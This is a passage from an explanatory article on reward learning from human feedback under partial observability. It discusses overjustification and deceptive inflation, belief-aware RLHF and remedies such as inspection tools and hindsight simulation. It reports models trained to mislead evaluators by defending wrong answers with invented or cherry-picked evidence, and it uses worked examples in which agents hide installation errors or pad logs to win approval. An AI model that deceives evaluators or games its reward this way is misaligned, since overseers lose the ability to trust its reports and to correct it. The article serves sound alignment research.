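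### False positives rose, but false negatives did not clearly fall

In the experiment closest to the theory, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For question answering, they tried a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of arguments about the passages. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

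They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program. Accuracy barely improved, but approval rose in all three settings.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Implied change in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
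| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | −1.0 points |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | +4.8 points |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | about 0 |

Wen and colleagues did not list false negatives among their measures, but the other figures give an estimate. Approval equals accuracy minus false negatives plus false positives, and the error rate equals false negatives plus false positives, all as shares of the answers. Subtracting one from the other gives

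$$\text{false negatives} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{error rate} - \text{approval} + \text{accuracy}).$$

The last column of the table assumes that accuracy stayed the same. If accuracy rose by a point, the change in false negatives would be half a point higher. With 250 questions per task, differences of this size could be noise, but they show no general fall in false negatives. Lang also reads the study as showing that false positives rose and false negatives did not fall, and expects that a fall would eventually appear with more models and a broader set of tasks.

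The trained models' behaviour also looked more like deceptive inflation than overjustification. The question-answering model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, whereas overjustification involves making good work visible.

In a follow-up in the same paper that comes closer to overjustification, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, the model had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, which often left evaluators unsure. The models trained on imitations of human judgment were less accurate than these models but gained more approval. By Lang and colleagues' lemma, they must have benefited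 from more overestimation, less underestimation or both. False positives account for at least part of the difference. Less underestimation may also account for some of it, since the study counted "unsure" as a rejection, but the study's measures don't separate the two effects.

Later work has weakened the whole experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models had not seen the passage at all. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only that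 setting and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the original setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that such truncation is common and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people short of time can't check long texts either. That makes the setup an example of partial observability. But Lang and colleagues' theory assumes that the policy observes everything, and a model that can't find the right answer has no good work to reveal, so the experiment was a poor place to look for overjustification.

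### Accuracy lost to legibility

Training a model to produce work that others can check is a closer analogy. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that rewarding a model only for correct solutions made its solutions hard for people to evaluate in limited time. The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a smaller model checking them would accept. People found these solutions easier to judge, but the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

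This resembles the case of the over-reporting student. Whether the prover meets the formal definition of overjustification depends on how often people reject its correct solutions compared with the more accurate model's. Either way, the cause is different, because the researchers set out to make solutions checkable, whereas the theory predicts that models will sacrifice performance to make their work more visible without being asked.

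The loss of accuracy from making solutions legible may not be fixed. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy, though the researchers judged the improvement qualitatively and left tests with people to future work. They also suspect that part of the original loss arose because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. If so, the training method caused some of the loss, rather than legibility itself.

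Long answers are a more familiar possible example of overjustification. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site produced longer responses of lower quality. The drop in quality fits overjustification, but the extra length might have raised ratings either by helping readers recognise good answers or by making poor answers look thorough, which would be deceptive inflation. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are verbose, so deceptive inflation is at least as likely an explanation.

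## Proposed remedies and their limits

Naive RLHF goes wrong because it treats the evaluator's feedback as a judgment of what the agent did, when the evaluator was judging what they thought the agent did. Lang and colleagues also tested belief-aware RLHF, which corrects this. If an evaluator marks down a silent log because they think the agent did nothing, a belief-aware learner lowers its estimate of the value of doing nothing and leaves its estimate for quiet installations mostly unchanged.

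### Learning from what the evaluator believed

Both versions fit a reward $R_\theta$ for each state, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward model, and add the rewards up into a return $G_\theta$. Both adjust $\theta$ until the model assigns the highest possible probability to the choices that the evaluator actually made. They differ in how they predict a choice. Naive RLHF compares the returns of the two sequences themselves, whereas belief-aware RLHF first averages the returns using the evaluator's beliefs:

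$$P_\theta(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big((B \cdot G_\theta)(\vec{o}) - (B \cdot G_\theta)(\vec{o}\,')\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(\vec{o}_k^{\,\text{chosen}} \succ \vec{o}_k^{\,\text{rejected}}\big).$$

Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ over $N$ comparisons. The learner needs actual numbers for both $B$ and $\beta$ to calculate it.

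In the NumPy example, the sceptical evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a log mentioning only Python hides a quiet NumPy installation. With enough comparisons, the learner can apply the correction by recovering the evaluator's score for each of the five possible logs, up to a constant, and working backwards from those scores.

| What the log shows | Evaluator's score | What the learner can deduce |
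|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Baseline |
| NumPy fails, no Python | −1 | A failure is worth −1 |
| Python, then NumPy fails | 0 | Python is worth 1 |
| Python, then a long record of NumPy | 5 | NumPy with a long record is worth 4 |
| Python only | 1.5 | Quiet NumPy is worth 5 |

The last line follows from $1.5 = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1 + x)$, which gives $x = 5$. The learner now assigns NumPy a value of 5 when the agent installs it quietly and 4 when the agent also displays the work, so it has learned that the display lowers the value by one point.

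The deduction works because each state has its own reward. A failure has the same reward with or without Python, so the learner can find the value of Python from unambiguous logs and use it to interpret the ambiguous one. If every sequence could have any return, the Python-only log would give one equation with two unknowns.

### What the comparisons leave open

Theorem 5.2 of *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes exactly how much a learner can find out this way, given unlimited comparisons and the correct $B$. A return function $\tilde{G}$ predicts the same choices as the true one if and only if

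$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. $\Gamma$ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for sequences, and its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every return function that is a sum of state rewards. The kernel of $B$, $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever they observe. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity. It consists of the changes that the evaluator's choices can't reveal and that state rewards can produce.

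The proof relies on the sigmoid being invertible. Two return functions that predict the same choices must therefore imply the same gaps between the evaluator's scores, so their scores can differ only by a constant. Once the learner subtracts that constant, the remaining difference between the return functions averages to zero under $B$, so it lies in the kernel.

In the NumPy example, the kernel contains one kind of change. Raising the return of "Python only" by 1 and lowering that of "Python and quiet NumPy" by 9 leaves the evaluator's score at 1.5. No set of state rewards can produce this change without also changing the score of some other log, so the ambiguity is zero. This result requires the evaluator to give quiet installation some probability, because the scores of an evaluator who was certain that silence meant idleness would reveal nothing about the value of quiet work. The ambiguity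 is also zero in the example where the agent detours through a worthless state to show that it avoided a terrible one.

In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. The true value of both is 10, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 6 for success without suppression and 14 for success with suppression fit the comparisons just as well. A learner that inferred those values could train the agent to hide its errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

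Lang and colleagues use this ambiguity to explain deceptive inflation, but the CUDA example contains another ambiguity that can bring back overjustification. In the setting with the futile installation, the evaluator suspects a hidden failure even when the log is empty, so no log provides a clean baseline for doing nothing. Suppose the learner infers rewards of −0.5 for a visible failure, −1 for a hidden one and 14.5 for a success, instead of the true −5, −6 and 10.

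| What the log shows | Score under the true rewards | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5.4 | −0.9 |
| CUDA fails, no drivers | −5 | −0.5 |
| Drivers only | −4.4 | 0.1 |
| Drivers, then CUDA fails | −4 | 0.5 |
| Drivers, then CUDA succeeds | 11 | 15.5 |

Every score rises by 4.5, so every comparison stays the same. But under the alternative rewards, an open attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth $1 + 0.1 \times 14.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 2$, compared with 1 for stopping after the drivers, so the agent would again make the futile attempt.

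### Results in the simulation

Lang and colleagues ran belief-aware RLHF in the same four simulated settings as naive RLHF, with the evaluator's exact beliefs built into the loss.

| Setting | Naive RLHF's choice | Belief-aware RLHF's choice | Truly optimal? | $\overline{E}^-$ after belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | Attempt, suppress errors | Attempt, suppress errors | No | 0 |
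| CUDA, 10% chance of success | Attempt, log errors | Stop | Yes | 5.4 |
| NumPy, trusting evaluator | Skip | Default logging | Yes | 0.25 |
| NumPy, sceptical evaluator | Verbose logging | Default logging | Yes | 2.25 |

Belief-aware RLHF found the optimal policy in all three settings where the naive policy met the definition of overjustification. It failed in the other setting, a case of pure deceptive inflation, because of the remaining ambiguity. The same ambiguity exists in the CUDA setting where the method succeeded, and Lang and colleagues "consider this to be luck". The theory therefore guarantees only the two NumPy results.

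The three optimal policies are an improvement, but the evaluator underestimates all of them, after underestimating none of the naive ones. If nothing else changes when overjustification is removed, the agent no longer gives up performance to make its behavior visible, so the evaluator sees less of what it does. A developer who compared the two training methods by the evaluator's ratings would still choose naive RLHF.

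### How accurate the belief model must be

Belief-aware RLHF requires the learner to know what the evaluator believed, instead of requiring the evaluator to see everything the agent did. Those beliefs can differ from person to person, and the learner can't estimate them from the same comparisons alone. In the NumPy example, the evaluator's score for the Python-only log is equally consistent with a 10% belief in a quiet installation worth 5 and a 25% belief in one worth 2. If the second is correct, verbose logging is the better policy. Lang and colleagues cite a more general 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong, who showed that a learner can't infer both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions.

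Theorem 5.4 offers some reassurance. Suppose that the ambiguity is zero and that the learner uses a slightly wrong belief matrix, which differs from $B$ by at most a small amount $\rho$. The error in the inferred return function then satisfies

$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \leq \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q,$$

where the double bars measure size and $Q$ depends only on $B$ and $\Gamma$. Halving the error in the beliefs halves the bound. But $Q$ can be very large when $B$ comes close to leaving an ambiguity, and the theorem covers only values of $\rho$ below a limit that shrinks in the same circumstances.

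In the NumPy example, overestimating the evaluator's belief by three percentage points is enough to restore the overjustification. If the learner estimates the evaluator's 10% belief as $\hat{p}$, it values a quiet installation at $0.5/\hat{p}$. Once $\hat{p}$ exceeds 12.5%, that value falls below 4 and the agent goes back to writing verbose logs.

Errors can matter even more in the example where a policy passes through a bad state to show that the episode began in a good one. Suppose some episodes also begin in the neutral state, which provides a baseline, and the evaluator thinks good and bad starts are equally likely. A learner that puts the evaluator's probability of a bad start at 45% instead of 50% would value the good state at −1 and the bad one at about 11.2, although their true values are 10 and −1. The policy would still take the detour, but now because the learner assigns the bad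 state a high value. This small error has such a large effect because 45% is close to about 47%, the assumed probability at which the comparisons don't determine the two values at all.

When ambiguity remains, belief-aware RLHF can do worse than naive RLHF. Example C.29 has three actions, two of which look the same to the evaluator. Suppose the lookalikes are each worth 1 and the third action is worth 2. Naive RLHF correctly chooses the third action, because averaging the lookalikes' equal values leaves them unchanged. A belief-aware learner that treats the lookalikes as equally likely can infer only that their values average 1, so it might value them at 5 and −3 and choose the one it values at 5.

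Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning algorithms that favour safe return functions or act conservatively when several return functions fit the feedback. Such caution could help in Example C.29, where only the third action has a known value. But it might also bring back a form of overjustification, since a learner that avoids outcomes of uncertain value will tend to prefer outcomes that the evaluator can identify.

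### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Patrick Forré replace beliefs about complete sequences of states with more realistic beliefs about features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The true return is the sum of the features present, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it. The evaluator's score is the same weighted sum, but over the features they believe are present.

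In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator judges four pieces of code and overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. Because they never believe they are looking at a vulnerability, a learner can't tell from their scores how much they dislike vulnerabilities, and could even conclude that they like them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability they notice solves the problem, even though they still misread the earlier one. Evaluators have to believe a feature is present at least some of the time, but they don't have to recognise every instance of it. For overjustification, this means that an evaluator can miss most quiet work as long as they sometimes give the agent credit for it.

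Lang and Forré also show that the learner doesn't need the evaluator's exact list of features. It can use a richer model, as long as that model can represent every combination of true returns and evaluator scores that the correct model can. A richer model may leave more ambiguity about the return function, but if it leaves none, the learner can infer the correct one.

Lang and Forré propose building a model of the evaluator's beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model, because there is evidence that these representations encode many human concepts in a simple, linear way. One network would represent what really happened, and another what the evaluator thinks happened. The second might be the same network with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this part of the proposal the most speculative and have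 not tested it.

Its simplest version requires only a small change to ordinary RLHF. The reward model receives only what the evaluator saw while it learns from comparisons, but receives everything when it later scores the agent's behaviour. In the NumPy example, it could learn to give low scores to logs that suggest an idle agent, rather than to quiet installations, and later give full credit when its input shows NumPy on the computer.

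This would address overjustification and deceptive inflation together, but only if the reward model interprets the log as the evaluator does. If it assigned a 50% chance to a quiet installation when the log was silent, it would value the installation at 1 and favour verbose logging again. Lang and Forré limit this version to cases where information is missing, so that a more capable reader could infer no more than the evaluator. They also note that their guarantee assumes numerical scores and does not hold when the reward model learns from comparisons, as in RLHF.

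Both theories assume the learned reward function has access to everything that happened. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that must estimate the hidden state from noisy observations, using an imperfect model of how the environment works. They split the error in the learned reward into a part that shrinks with more comparisons, a part from the imperfect model, and a part from a technique that keeps the estimate stable. More comparisons can't remove the error from the imperfect model.

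Their work addresses mistaken beliefs held by the learner, not the evaluator, so it isn't a remedy for overjustification. But it shows that a real system might have to cope with both. Their guarantee also requires the effects of the environment's past states to fade quickly enough for errors in the learner's estimates to fade too. That condition fails when software stays on a computer after the agent installs it.

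### Letting the evaluator see more

Other remedies improve the evaluator's information instead of modelling their beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments based on full observations with many cheap ones based on partial observations, citing Mallen and Belrose's 2024 work on the trade-off between label quantity and quality. The combination could address both failures, because a full view reveals overlooked successes as well as hidden mistakes.

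Pooling the two kinds of judgment would be inefficient, however. If the reward model learned the average of all the scores for a sequence, then with the sceptical evaluator in the NumPy example, more than 78% of the scores would have to come from full observations for default logging to score higher than verbose logging. With the trusting evaluator, more than 58% would have to come from full observations to stop the agent from skipping NumPy. A learner that knew which judgments came from full observations would need far fewer of them, because it could rely on those to value work that leaves little in the log.

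Inspection tools can make it easier for evaluators to get a full view, but which failure they prevent depends on what they reveal. Lang and Forré mention research in which critiques written by an AI model helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. Tools that find flaws mainly counter deceptive inflation. They would also remove the overjustification in the CUDA example, where the agent makes a futile attempt only to show that it isn't hiding a failure. They would not help with the agent that writes verbose logs, because the evaluator suspects it of idleness, not of concealing a mistake. That agent needs a tool that confirms good work, such as a command that lists the installed packages. Evaluators might need the tool only during training, so it could be worthwhile even if each check took more effort than reading a long log.

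Evaluators could also wait to give feedback until they have seen the consequences of the AI's behaviour. RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a 2025 method, shows people simulated consequences before collecting their feedback. If evaluators saw that a program requiring NumPy ran successfully, they would know that the agent had installed NumPy, however short the log. This could reduce both overjustification and inflation, provided that the simulation reflects what the agent did. Unless a failed installation caused damage that showed up later, the method would help less in the CUDA example, because CUDA is missing whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

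Finally, the evaluator could ask the agent what it did. A truthful one-line answer would remove the need for a verbose log, just as the one-line note did for the doctoral student. But an agent that had skipped NumPy could give the same answer, so querying helps with overjustification only if the evaluator has good reason to believe the answers. Lang and colleagues compare this to eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world. They describe that problem as unsolved, partly because it requires translating the system's internal concepts into human ones.
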